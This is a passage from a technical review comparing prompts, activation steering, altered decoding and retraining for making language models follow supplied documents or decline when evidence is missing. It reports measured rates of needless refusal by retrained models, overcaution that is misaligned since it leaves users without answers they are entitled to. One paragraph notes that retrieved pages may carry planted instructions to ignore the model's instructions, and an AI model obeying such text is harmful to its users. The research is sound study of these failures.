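Anand and colleagues argue that the prompt works because it attributes the passage to a trusted source, but nothing in the prompt gives the model a reason to trust Bob. A simpler explanation is that the prompt changes the question from who runs Starbucks to who Bob thinks runs it. If the doctored page names Mary Quant, "Mary Quant" is a correct answer to the new question even though she doesn't run Starbucks, so the model can give it without contradicting what it remembers.

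### Four combinations of prompt and steering

The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer on ConFiQA. Steering means adding the ContextFocus vector at strength 2.

| Model | Questions | Plain prompt | Opinion prompt | Plain prompt and steering | Opinion prompt and steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One fact | 35.3% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chain with one false fact | 30.2% | 36.9% | 54.5% | 48.9% |
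| Llama-3.1-8B | Chain of false facts | 12.5% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B | One fact | 58.9% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Chain with one false fact | 29.3% | 42.0% | 40.5% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Chain of false facts | 19.7% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | One fact | 47.3% | 64.0% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chain with one false fact | 37.1% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
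| Llama-3.1-70B | Chain of false facts | 28.8% | 50.6% | 40.9% | 53.4% |

On single facts, changing the prompt and steering the model produced scores within 2 points of each other in all three models. Anand and colleagues drew 1,500 random questions for each run, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could be chance.

On chains, which are questions that need several facts, the better choice depended on the model. Steering beat the opinion prompt by 18 and 23 points in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly tied with it in Mistral-7B, and lost to it by 5 and 10 points in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested.

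On chains of false facts, the opinion prompt worked better than steering in the 70-billion-parameter model, apparently because it helped the model reach the end of the chain. With the prompt, 29.4% of responses gave neither the remembered answer nor the one that followed from the false facts, compared with 42.5% with steering. The advantage didn't come from relying less on memory, since the model gave the remembered answer 20.0% of the time with the prompt and 16.5% with steering.

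Adding steering to the opinion prompt raised the passage-answer rate in all nine rows, although the gains of 2 to 3 points on the larger Llama's chains may be due to chance. Adding the opinion prompt to steering raised the rate in seven rows and lowered it in two. Both drops were in Llama-3.1-8B, from 54.5% to 48.9% on chains with one false fact and from 53.3% to 48.6% on chains of false facts.

Anand and colleagues don't explain these two drops. The memory-answer rate hardly changed in either case, so the model did not replace the lost answers with answers from memory. Much the same happened when the researchers raised the steering strength from 2 to 3 without changing the prompt. The opinion prompt and the vector together may steer the model too strongly. If so, a lower strength would work better with that prompt. The researchers used strength 2 with both.

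### An instruction in every column

The table has no column for a model without instructions. Even the plain prompt tells the model to answer from the context, so "steering" here refers to steering combined with a written instruction.

The vector also contains the effect of instructions, because Anand and colleagues built it by averaging over prompts with wordings such as "Provide answers based solely on the context you are given." So part of the vector repeats the effect of an instruction that the plain prompt already includes. Adding only that part still made Llama-3.1-8B follow the passage more often on NQ-Swap, so one written instruction evidently doesn't produce the full effect that instructions can have.

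More effort on the prompt might have achieved the same thing. Anand and colleagues used 200 questions to find the best layer for the vector, but they tried only two prompts, without tuning either. A developer could write thirty prompts and use the same 200 questions to pick the best one. Both prompts also limit the reply to one sentence, which leaves little room for questions that require working through a chain of facts. A prompt that let the model write out each step might help more on such questions than either the opinion prompt or the vector.

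Results from other steering studies are also mixed. JuICE, which edits attention heads, clearly beat a plain instruction in Gemma-2b but only barely in LLaMA3-8B. In Minder and colleagues' test, written instructions beat the edit along one direction.

Lou and colleagues do not compare their vector with instructions. They compare it with eight other methods, all of which alter the model's internal state or its choice of words. Their standard prompt consists of the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", with no system prompt. The gains of 6 to 19 points on NQ-Swap are therefore relative to a model that nobody had told to follow the passage. One sentence of instruction might have closed much of that gap without requiring tuning or access to the model's internals.

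One of Lou and colleagues' test sets, MemoTrap, comes close to a comparison. The model is told to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow", so the instruction itself conflicts with memory. Llama-3.1-8B gave the requested ending 30.0% of the time without steering and 53.3% with it, while Gemma-2-9B improved only from 16.2% to 20.2%. So a vector built from contradicting passages can help a model obey an instruction it mostly ignores, at least in Llama. They did not try wording the request more forcefully.

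### Asking the model to decline

Lavi and colleagues compared the abstain-aware prompt with a prompt that just asks the model to answer, and with two detectors that read the model's activations: their difference-in-means direction for unanswerability and a trained classifier. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each written reply declined to answer, and its judgments matched human labels on all 50 replies they checked.

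Both detectors caught more of the unanswerable questions than either prompt did, and had higher F1 scores averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions. On the dataset used to build the direction, its average F1 was 83.7 in Llama-3-8B and 82.4 in Gemma-3-12B.

This comparison favours the detectors. The researchers judged the prompts by what the model wrote, but judged each direction by whether a score exceeded a threshold, which did not affect any reply. They also built and tuned each direction with labelled questions, while the prompt had no labelled examples. When they used the direction at full strength to change replies, the model declined nearly everything.

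The direction also depends on the prompt. Lavi and colleagues recorded all activations while the model processed the abstain-aware instruction, so they compared the prompt alone with the prompt plus a detector. The instruction may be what makes the model check for a missing answer before it replies. Repeating the test with activations from the ordinary prompt would show how much of the signal is present without the instruction.

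Luo and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B was fairer because it compared the model's reply and the detector's output on the same question. The difference-in-means detector was about 11 points more accurate than the model's own reply. It still had the advantage of a threshold fitted to each dataset, but a gap of that size suggests that the model's activations contain information that its replies leave out.

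A prompt for a document-based system needs to cover both passages that contradict memory and passages that lack the answer, but the opinion prompt addresses only the first and the abstain-aware prompt only the second. An instruction to decline could also make the model decline more often when the passage contains the answer. Anand and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage stating that *Oppenheimer* had won Best Picture at the 2024 Oscars, and asked which film had won. The unsteered model replied that it had no information about the ceremony, apparently because its memory lacked the answer. Steering at strength 1 produced the right answer.

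### Prompts and vectors on wider tests

The best-known comparison of steering and prompting is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each of hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the model has to carry out an ordinary request while working the concept into its reply. Another model rates the reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how well it meets the request (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

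overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 0.5 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1, below its ordinary average of 1.5. A vector therefore scores badly if it forces the concept into every sentence and ruins the reply.

In the original results, prompting far outperformed difference-in-means vectors and single SAE latents. Two studies from 2026 have partly overturned that result by training vectors instead of computing them from averages. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns the direction and its strength together from 72 example replies per concept, then adds the vector at only four tokens of the prompt. The model reuses its internal record of the prompt as it writes, so the edit still affects the whole reply. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trains vectors for every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token.

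| Model and layer | Prompt | Difference in means | Trained, four prompt tokens | Trained, varying strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | Not tested | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 1.06 | Not tested | 1.10 | Not tested |

The trained vectors beat prompting in four of these five comparisons, but two of the leads are only about 0.04 points, and the Qwen test used 100 concepts instead of 500. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that the vectors did better because the steered replies expressed the concept more strongly, and that in Gemma-2-2B these replies were noticeably less relevant to the request.

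Difference in means still does worse than prompting, scoring less than half as much wherever the researchers tested it. ContextFocus and the vector from Lou and colleagues are both differences in means. ContextFocus compared better with prompting on knowledge conflicts, perhaps because that task is easier. A model with a passage in its prompt only has to choose between two answers already available, while on AxBench it has to bring in something unrelated.

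Steering also hurt accuracy more than prompting did when the task was hard. Bao and colleagues gave the models arithmetic word problems while pushing them toward a concept. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% of the problems normally, 93.4% when a prompt asked for the concept, 78.2% when the steering vector was applied at four tokens, and 6.6% when it was applied at every token. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 93.0%, 88.6%, 68.4% and 8.6%.

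Those prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, closer to a real RAG prompt than a single question is. At that length, written instructions were also better at getting the concept into the reply, scoring 1.33 against 0.49 for the four-token vector in Gemma-2-9B, and 1.47 against 1.04 in Qwen. A vector toward the passage might interfere less with the task, since the task is to read the passage. But these results are a reason to test such vectors on long prompts before relying on them.

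Vectors had a clear advantage when Bao and colleagues added requests to leave the concept out. Written instructions were the easiest to override, and steering at every token was the hardest, though it also reduced the model's accuracy the most. A retrieved page could contain text telling the model to ignore its instructions, and such text can't override a vector in quite the same way. However, a vector that makes the model rely more on the page might also make it more likely to follow any instructions the page contains.

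### Turning an instruction into a vector

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from the difference between prompts with and without a formatting instruction, the same idea as the instruction part of ContextFocus. Heyman and Vandeputte re-ran these vectors on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies follow such instructions. They also trained their own single-layer vectors with varying strength. The table shows how often each model's replies followed the instruction.

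| Model | Neither | Instruction vector | Written instruction | Both | Trained vector | Trained vector and written instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% | 62.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% | 54.9% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% |

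A steering vector averaged over instructions of one type is a poor substitute for the written instruction, partly because 5 of the 12 types contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that one vector per type can't specify. When those types are excluded, the trained single-layer vectors beat the written instruction in two of the four models. The same limit applies to documents. A vector can make the model favour the supplied passage in general, but it can't specify which of three retrieved pages to believe, as a written instruction can.

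As on ConFiQA, combining the trained vector with the written instruction did best. The combination scored between 7 and 24 points higher than the instruction alone, but its replies were less coherent in all four models, though only slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

Heyman and Vandeputte also found out why a fixed vector imitates a prompt badly. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction and ran the same text through the model with and without that instruction. At each token i of the reply, the instruction's effect is the difference between the two activations:

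Δᵢ = hᵢ (with instruction) − hᵢ (without instruction)

A prompt that made Llama-3.2-3B flatter the user changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering instead adds the same vector at every token. At the layer being edited, this left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, and later layers only partly corrected the mismatch.

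Their own method calculates a strength for each token from the activation itself:

h′ = h + m · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the edited activations match those the prompt produces. In the toy example, v = (2, −1, 0), w = (1, 0, 0), b = −1 and m = 1. The activation (1, 2, 3) gives a strength of max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 and stays unchanged. The activation (3, 2, 3) gives a strength of max(0, 3 − 1) = 2 and becomes (7, 0, 3).

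This made a large difference for personality traits. At the same coherence as prompting, a difference-in-means vector scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for expressing the trait, depending on the model. Prompting scored 72 to 96, and the trained vectors at every layer scored 84 to 96. The researchers did not test instructions to follow a passage. If such instructions also act mainly at a few tokens, perhaps just before the model names a person or a date, a vector that acts only at those tokens could disturb the rest of the answer less.

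### Do the two effects add up?

Prompting and steering may shift the same internal quantity. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both as changes to the log-odds of a behaviour, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Their account, first released in November 2025, starts from Bayes' rule:

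log-odds after the prompt = log-odds before it + weight of evidence in the prompt

They treat examples in the prompt as evidence. Each further example counts for less than the one before, so N examples contribute γ·N^(1−r), where r sets how quickly the effect tapers off. Steering shifts the starting point. If the model reads a concept from its activations by a weighted sum, then adding m copies of a fixed vector changes that sum by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt. Together these give

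log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−r)

Here b is the model's starting tendency and a is its sensitivity to the vector.

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and r = 0.5. With no examples and no steering, the model shows the behaviour 1.8% of the time. Steering at m = 1 raises the log-odds to −2, or 12%. Nine examples without steering raise them to −1, or 27%. Using both raises them to +1, or 73%, and this percentage-point gain is about twice the sum of the two separate gains. The model reaches 50% after 16 examples without steering and after 4 with it.

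Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples of answers that matched a personality, such as a narcissistic one. After they fitted the four constants, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. They fitted the formula to averages over many questions, not to single replies. The formula breaks down at high strengths, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

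They did not test written instructions or supplied passages, but the ConFiQA results allow a rough check. If the effects of the opinion prompt and the vector add up in log-odds, then the odds themselves multiply. With the odds taken as the passage-answer rate divided by the memory-answer rate,

expected odds with both = (odds with opinion prompt × odds with steering) / odds with neither

For single facts in Mistral-7B, the formula gives 4.27 × 4.05 / 2.58, or about 6.7 to 1, close to the actual odds of 6.5 to 1. It gives 32 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the actual odds were 10 to 1, and 10.7 to 1 in Llama-3.1-70B, where they were 6.7 to 1.

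Combining the opinion prompt with the vector produced a smaller benefit than the formula predicted in all nine rows of the ConFiQA table. The two may have overlapping effects, since the vector was built with instructions. Too much steering could also explain the shortfall, by pushing the model outside the range where the formula works. In either case, a developer can't predict the benefit of using both from the benefit of each alone, and has to measure it.

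### Who can steer at all

Steering needs access to the model's activations. Lou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because it can't be applied directly to closed models that people reach only through an interface. The company that runs a closed model can steer it, but its customers can usually change only the prompt. Probes and detectors that read activations need the same access.

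For simple conflicts, those customers have little to gain from steering. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the three closed models gave the answer stated in a single false sentence at least 97% of the time. Declining is harder for these models, but customers can give them an explicit way to decline, as the abstain-aware prompt does.

They could also run a detector on a small open-weight model, which would process the passage and question first, and send the question to the closed model only if the passage seemed to contain the answer. But the detector would be limited by the small model's ability to find the answer, so it might hold back questions that a stronger model could have answered from the passage.

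## How does steering compare with altered decoding and retraining?

Steering has worked better than altered decoding at getting models to follow passages that contradict their memory, and about as well as retraining while using far fewer resources. Retraining works better than steering when both methods learn from the same examples or use a better prompt. It also looks more promising for getting models to decline when evidence is missing, although some retrained models decline more than half of the questions they could answer.

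### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step in which a model turns its scores for all possible next tokens into a choice. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed this step to favour the passage. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it, and combines the scores:

new score = (1 + a) · score with passage − a · score without passage

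At a = 0 this is ordinary decoding. Take the Starbucks question, with only two possible words and a = 1:

| Word | Score with passage | Score without passage | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niccol | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Johnson | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Under ordinary decoding, the model still gives "Johnson" a probability of 73%. But the passage has raised the score for "Niccol" by 2 and lowered the score for "Johnson" by 1. Context-aware decoding applies those changes a second time, which gives "Niccol" a probability of 88%.

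The formula is equivalent to the score with the passage plus a · (score with passage − score without passage). This has the same form as steering, h′ = h + m·v, and the changes of +2 and −1 match the first two entries of the toy steering vector (2, −1, 0). Each word's score comes from multiplying the last activation by a fixed vector, so context-aware decoding has the same effect, apart from a rescaling step, as adding a · (h with passage − h without passage) to that activation. The vector v_passage, which Anand and colleagues tested, is the average of the same difference over many questions, taken at an earlier layer.

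Averaging makes the vector less specific. For a single question, the difference includes the answer, with more "Niccol" and less "Johnson". Over 1,500 questions, the names mostly cancel, leaving a general push toward the passage. Later layers then have to turn that push into a name. Altered decoding gives a more specific correction, but it needs the second run for every token.

On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's exact-match score from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

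The method can produce a wrong answer when the passage and memory agree, because the formula subtracts the support from memory even when that support is correct. Suppose a newer model has learned that Niccol runs Starbucks and is given a report that names both Niccol and Mike Grams, the chief operating officer. "Niccol" scores 5 with or without the report, while "Grams" scores 3 with it and 0 without it. Ordinary decoding picks "Niccol", but at a = 1 the scores become 5 for "Niccol" and 6 for "Grams", so the model answers "Grams".

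### Intervening only on a conflict

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how context-aware decoding affects accuracy on Natural Questions. The method lowered LLaMA2-13B's exact-match score from 73.1% to 67.5% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, and raised it only from 38.5% to 40.5% when the two conflicted.

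Their own method, COIECD, tries to detect conflicts first. At the settings they used, it applies context-aware decoding with a = 1 to words it flags as conflicting and ordinary decoding to the rest. To flag words, it compares how surprising each one is, given the passage, with the model's overall uncertainty (entropy) without the passage:

shift = −log p(word, with passage) − entropy without passage

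A softmax then turns the shifts into shares that add up to 1, and COIECD flags words with unusually low or high shares. However, the entropy is the same for every word, and subtracting the same amount from every input doesn't change a softmax's output. The published test therefore doesn't depend on what the model predicts without the passage. In effect, it flags the most likely words only when the second most likely word has more than a quarter of the top word's probability.

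COIECD detects a model's uncertainty, which can be low even when the passage contradicts the model's memory. If a model is given the current Starbucks report and still assigns "Johnson" a probability of 95%, COIECD leaves the answer unchanged. The test still prevents most of the harm. LLaMA2-13B scored 72.4% when the passage and memory agreed and 39.9% when they conflicted.

CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), uses both predictions in its test:

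confidence gain = entropy without passage − entropy with passage

Suppose that without the passage a model gives "Johnson" 90% and another name 10%, for an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If the passage leaves it evenly split between two names, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the gain is −0.53. CK-PLUG treats a negative gain as a conflict and changes the scores:

new score = α · score without passage + (1 − α) · (score with passage − score without passage)

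With the scores from the first example, α = 0 counts only the passage's effect, giving "Niccol" 2 and "Johnson" −1. At α = 1, the scores are 0 and 4, the same as from memory alone. At α = 0.5, they are 1 and 1.5, so "Johnson" ranks higher, as it does under ordinary decoding.

Adjusting α gives a wide range of control. On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama-3-8B had a memory ratio of 43.5% normally, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. An automatic mode sets α from the two entropies. On six tasks with ordinary retrieved passages, this mode changed the same model's scores by −0.3 to +3.6 points.

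Lou and colleagues compared steering with CK-PLUG, a decoding method, on four models and two datasets. When the goal was to follow the passage, their own steering vector scored higher than CK-PLUG in all eight comparisons, by about 1 to 6 points. But CK-PLUG beat ContextFocus, another steering vector, in six of the eight, so whether steering outperforms altered decoding depends on which vector and decoding method a developer picks.

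### Training on pairs of answers

Retraining changes the weights themselves. Bi and colleagues used their ConFiQA data to train models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Each example has a passage containing a false fact, a question and two answers with their reasoning. The faithful answer follows the passage, and the stubborn one follows the real facts. Training minimises

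loss = −log σ(β · [log r_faithful − log r_stubborn])

Here r is an answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful answer and halves that of the stubborn one, the loss at β = 1 falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

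This method, Context-DPO, raised Llama-3-8B's passage-answer rate on single facts from 35.8% to 69.7%. Training on the faithful answers alone raised it only to 36.9%. Including the stubborn answers therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the small gain from the simpler training could also mean that it was too light.

A retrained model relies on the passage to the same degree for every user, while a developer can change the steering strength or CK-PLUG's α for each request. Some methods fall in between, such as SPARK, which trains gates but leaves the original weights unchanged.

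### Results on ConFiQA

Anand and colleagues ran COIECD and Context-DPO on the same models as ContextFocus. The table shows how often the models gave the passage's answer, first with the plain prompt and then with the "in Bob's opinion" prompt.

| Model | Questions | COIECD | Context-DPO | Steering | COIECD, opinion prompt | Context-DPO, opinion prompt | Steering, opinion prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
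| Llama-3.1-8B | One fact | 35.5% | 58.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 81.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chain with one false fact | 34.1% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.9% | 59.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chain of false facts | 14.8% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B | One fact | 62.1% | 72.9% | 67.8% | 71.0% | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Chain with one false fact | 32.9% | 42.2% | 40.5% | 45.0% | 57.3% | 51.4% |
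| Mistral-7B | Chain of false facts | 25.9% | 32.9% | 35.1% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 50.6% |

Steering beat COIECD in all 12 comparisons. With the plain prompt, COIECD barely changed Llama's baseline rate of 35.3% on single facts. This may be because Llama was usually confident in its remembered answer, and COIECD acts only when the model is uncertain.

With the plain prompt, steering and Context-DPO each scored higher in three of the six comparisons. With the opinion prompt, Context-DPO scored higher in all six, by 2 to 11 points, though a lower steering strength might have narrowed the gap.

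The two methods also learned from different data. Context-DPO was trained on 13,500 ConFiQA examples, while the steering vector was built from NQ-Swap, which worked better for it than ConFiQA. With the plain prompt, Llama steered by a vector built from the same ConFiQA examples gave the passage's answer 55.1%, 43.6% and 25.6% of the time on the three kinds of question, compared with 58.4%, 57.5% and 46.3% for Context-DPO. So retraining worked better than steering when both used the same data, especially on chains. Anand and colleagues did not train Context-DPO on NQ-Swap, so their results don't show whether it would also benefit from those examples.

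### Data and time

Building a vector from 1,500 examples took 13 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, while training Context-DPO on 13,500 examples took 5.6 hours. The gap is smaller when both methods use the same amount of data. With 1,500 examples, Context-DPO took 32 minutes, although Anand and colleagues did not test how well the resulting model worked. With 13,500, building the vector took 2 hours.

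The time to compute the vector apparently excludes the search for the best layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that search requires answering 200 questions with steering at each of 32 layers, or 6,400 answers in total. At 1.25 seconds per answer, this would take about 2.2 hours one at a time, though batching would be faster.

The next table shows the average time to write an answer on ConFiQA. The last column divides that time by the length of the final answer.

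| Model | Method | Tokens | Seconds | Milliseconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 31.2 | 1.91 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | COIECD | 36.1 | 5.00 | 139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Context-DPO | 28.1 | 1.80 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering | 15.6 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | Unsteered | 27.1 | 1.16 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | COIECD | 27.8 | 4.25 | 153 |
| Mistral-7B | Context-DPO | 33.1 | 2.07 | 63 |
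| Mistral-7B | Steering | 24.9 | 1.18 | 47 |

On Llama, steering took a quarter of the time COIECD did, but its answers were less than half as long. Per token, COIECD took 1.7 times as long as steering on Llama and 3.2 times as long on Mistral, where the answers were closer in length. Anand and colleagues count three runs of the model for COIECD, while Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding.

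The steered Llama answered faster than the unsteered one only because its answers were half as long. It was about 30% slower per token, perhaps because any fixed overhead per answer is spread over fewer tokens.

### Training a model to abstain

Context-DPO's training passages always contain an answer, so they don't train a model to decline. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples both with and without the evidence needed to answer. They collected passages with several search systems, made sure half the examples included the evidence, and replaced the evidence in the other half with distracting passages.

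GRACE trains models with reinforcement learning. A response earns 0.5 points for the right format and 1 more for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient and the model recognises this, it can earn further points for quoting the evidence and answering correctly. A wrong judgement ends the scoring, so a correct guess from memory earns nothing extra. When a GRACE model finds the evidence insufficient, it gives a warning but may still answer from memory, and a system with strict sourcing rules would have to remove that answer.

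The table shows how often models answered correctly when the evidence was present and abstained or gave a warning when it was missing. QASPER's questions are about scientific papers, and HotpotQA's questions each require several facts. Trust-Align is an earlier method that uses preference training.

| Model | QASPER, answered correctly | QASPER, abstained | HotpotQA, answered correctly | HotpotQA, abstained |
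| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, GRACE greatly increased correct abstention with little loss of correct answers. On HotpotQA, it made Llama answer far more questions but halved its correct abstention. These scores don't separate wrong answers from needless refusals.

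Thakur and colleagues measured needless refusals directly when they tested three trained models on *DeclineCraft*, the Minecraft benchmark. Training with Trust-Align raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model also refused 56.4% of answerable questions. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 57.3% of them. Trust-Align teaches models to answer only from documents, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. A refusal can therefore be scored as needless even when the search missed the right passage. But the search found that passage for 91% of answerable questions, so missing passages can explain only about 9 percentage points of the needless refusals.

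The third model came from *Abstain-R1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to decline and state what information is missing. The reinforcement learning took about 20 hours of A100 time. The model's correct-abstention rate was 87.7% and its over-abstention rate was 26.9%, compared with 75.7% and 24.1% for the original model with the same prompt.

Training raised Abstain-R1's correct abstention by 12 points over its starting point and its over-abstention by about 3 points, an improvement for a small model. By comparison, Lavi and colleagues' steering vector at full strength made models decline nearly everything. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training only moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining, but this holds relative to the best of all the models they tested, many of them much larger.

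The share of unanswerable questions in the training examples affects this balance. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a question-answering model for banks, varied this share from 10% to 30%, and 22% worked best. With too few of them the model gave unsupported answers, and above 26% it declined too many questions it could have answered.

A retrained model still needs a good prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

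## What goes wrong when a model is pushed toward its documents?

Steering a model toward its documents can make it use irrelevant or false text. This can work against the aim of getting it to decline when the passage lacks the answer. No steering study appears to have measured both effects with the same vector, so nobody knows how large the conflict is.

### Two aims, one vector

Suppose a model has only the report on Starbucks store closures and is asked who the chief executive is. Steering it toward the report should make it less likely to answer from memory, but may make it more likely to give the wrong answer "Mike Grams".

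Xin and colleagues steered both choices in one model but tested each latent only on the choice they wanted it to change. In one encouraging example from ContextFocus, a moderately steered model still pointed out that its passage didn't mention a prophecy.

Zhang and colleagues measured both behaviours in unsteered models, using their benchmark of paired passages. Of the 39 models they tested, 34 answered without evidence more often than they needlessly declined. The table covers the part of the benchmark whose passages contradict real-world facts, and shows results for three models that Lou and colleagues steered.

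| Model | Declined although the passage had the answer | Answered although the passage lacked it | Handled both passages correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.5% | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 45.8% | 14.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.8% | 46.3% | 28.8% |

With ordinary passages, Llama needlessly declined only 3.8% of the time and Qwen 13.9%, so a contradiction with memory can itself make a model decline. Pushing a model toward the passage would probably reduce those refusals, but it could also increase the unsupported answers in the middle column, which are already common in Llama and Gemma.

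In Zhang and colleagues' retraining tests, as with FinRAG-12B, more examples with answers led to more unsupported answers, and more examples of abstention led to more needless refusals. When the two kinds of example came from different datasets, the models learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence. Running the same benchmark with a steering vector at several strengths would directly measure the conflict between the two aims.

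### Irrelevant passages

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reports the closest steering experiment. It tested five ways of finding a steering direction on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples from NQ-Swap. Most of the methods contrasted pairs with the same passage and question but different answers, one from the passage and one from memory.

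They then asked some questions with a passage that contradicted the model's memory, some with no passage, and some with a distractor, which is an on-topic passage that lacks the answer. For a question about who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, the distractor said that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996. The table gives the results for difference in means.

| Model | Passage's answer, contradicting passage | Remembered answer, no passage | Remembered answer, distractor |
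| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Steering hardly affected what the models could recall without a passage, but it made them much worse at recalling the answer when a distractor was present. The other four methods had the same effect. In all 20 combinations of model and method, the passage-answer rate rose by 8 to 27 points and accuracy with distractors fell by 10 to 25 points. In 13 of the 20, accuracy fell by more than the passage-answer rate rose.

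Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic mostly held up. The main exception was a vector trained directly to produce the passage's answers, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 27 points on MMLU and 17 on arithmetic problems. A developer who tested only general ability and recall without a passage would have approved most of these vectors.

Goyal and Daumé conclude that the steered models absorb more irrelevant text, but their scoring doesn't show this directly. They counted only exact matches with the remembered answer as correct, so a wrong answer such as "Kentucky Wildcats" and declining to answer both counted as failures. For a system that must answer only from documents, declining would have been correct. Copying seems the more likely explanation for the failures, because training rewarded answers taken from a passage and never rewarded declining. Zhao and Wu also found that a fixed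 vector made a model copy from irrelevant notes more often.

Decoding methods that favour the supplied passage can cause similar trouble. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) tested such methods in systems that search only once and so often miss the paragraph with the answer. The methods brought no consistent gain, and they lowered a Qwen model's scores on every dataset. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), a model read a passage and correctly answered "Sam Elliott", but three such methods changed the answer to "Woody Harrelson".

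Yeh and Li's finding that on-topic passages are harder to reject than random ones also holds for legal questions. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models refused 95% of questions when the passages were random, but they more readily mistook passages for evidence if a search had found those passages by matching words or meaning.

### Can training or targeted edits prevent this?

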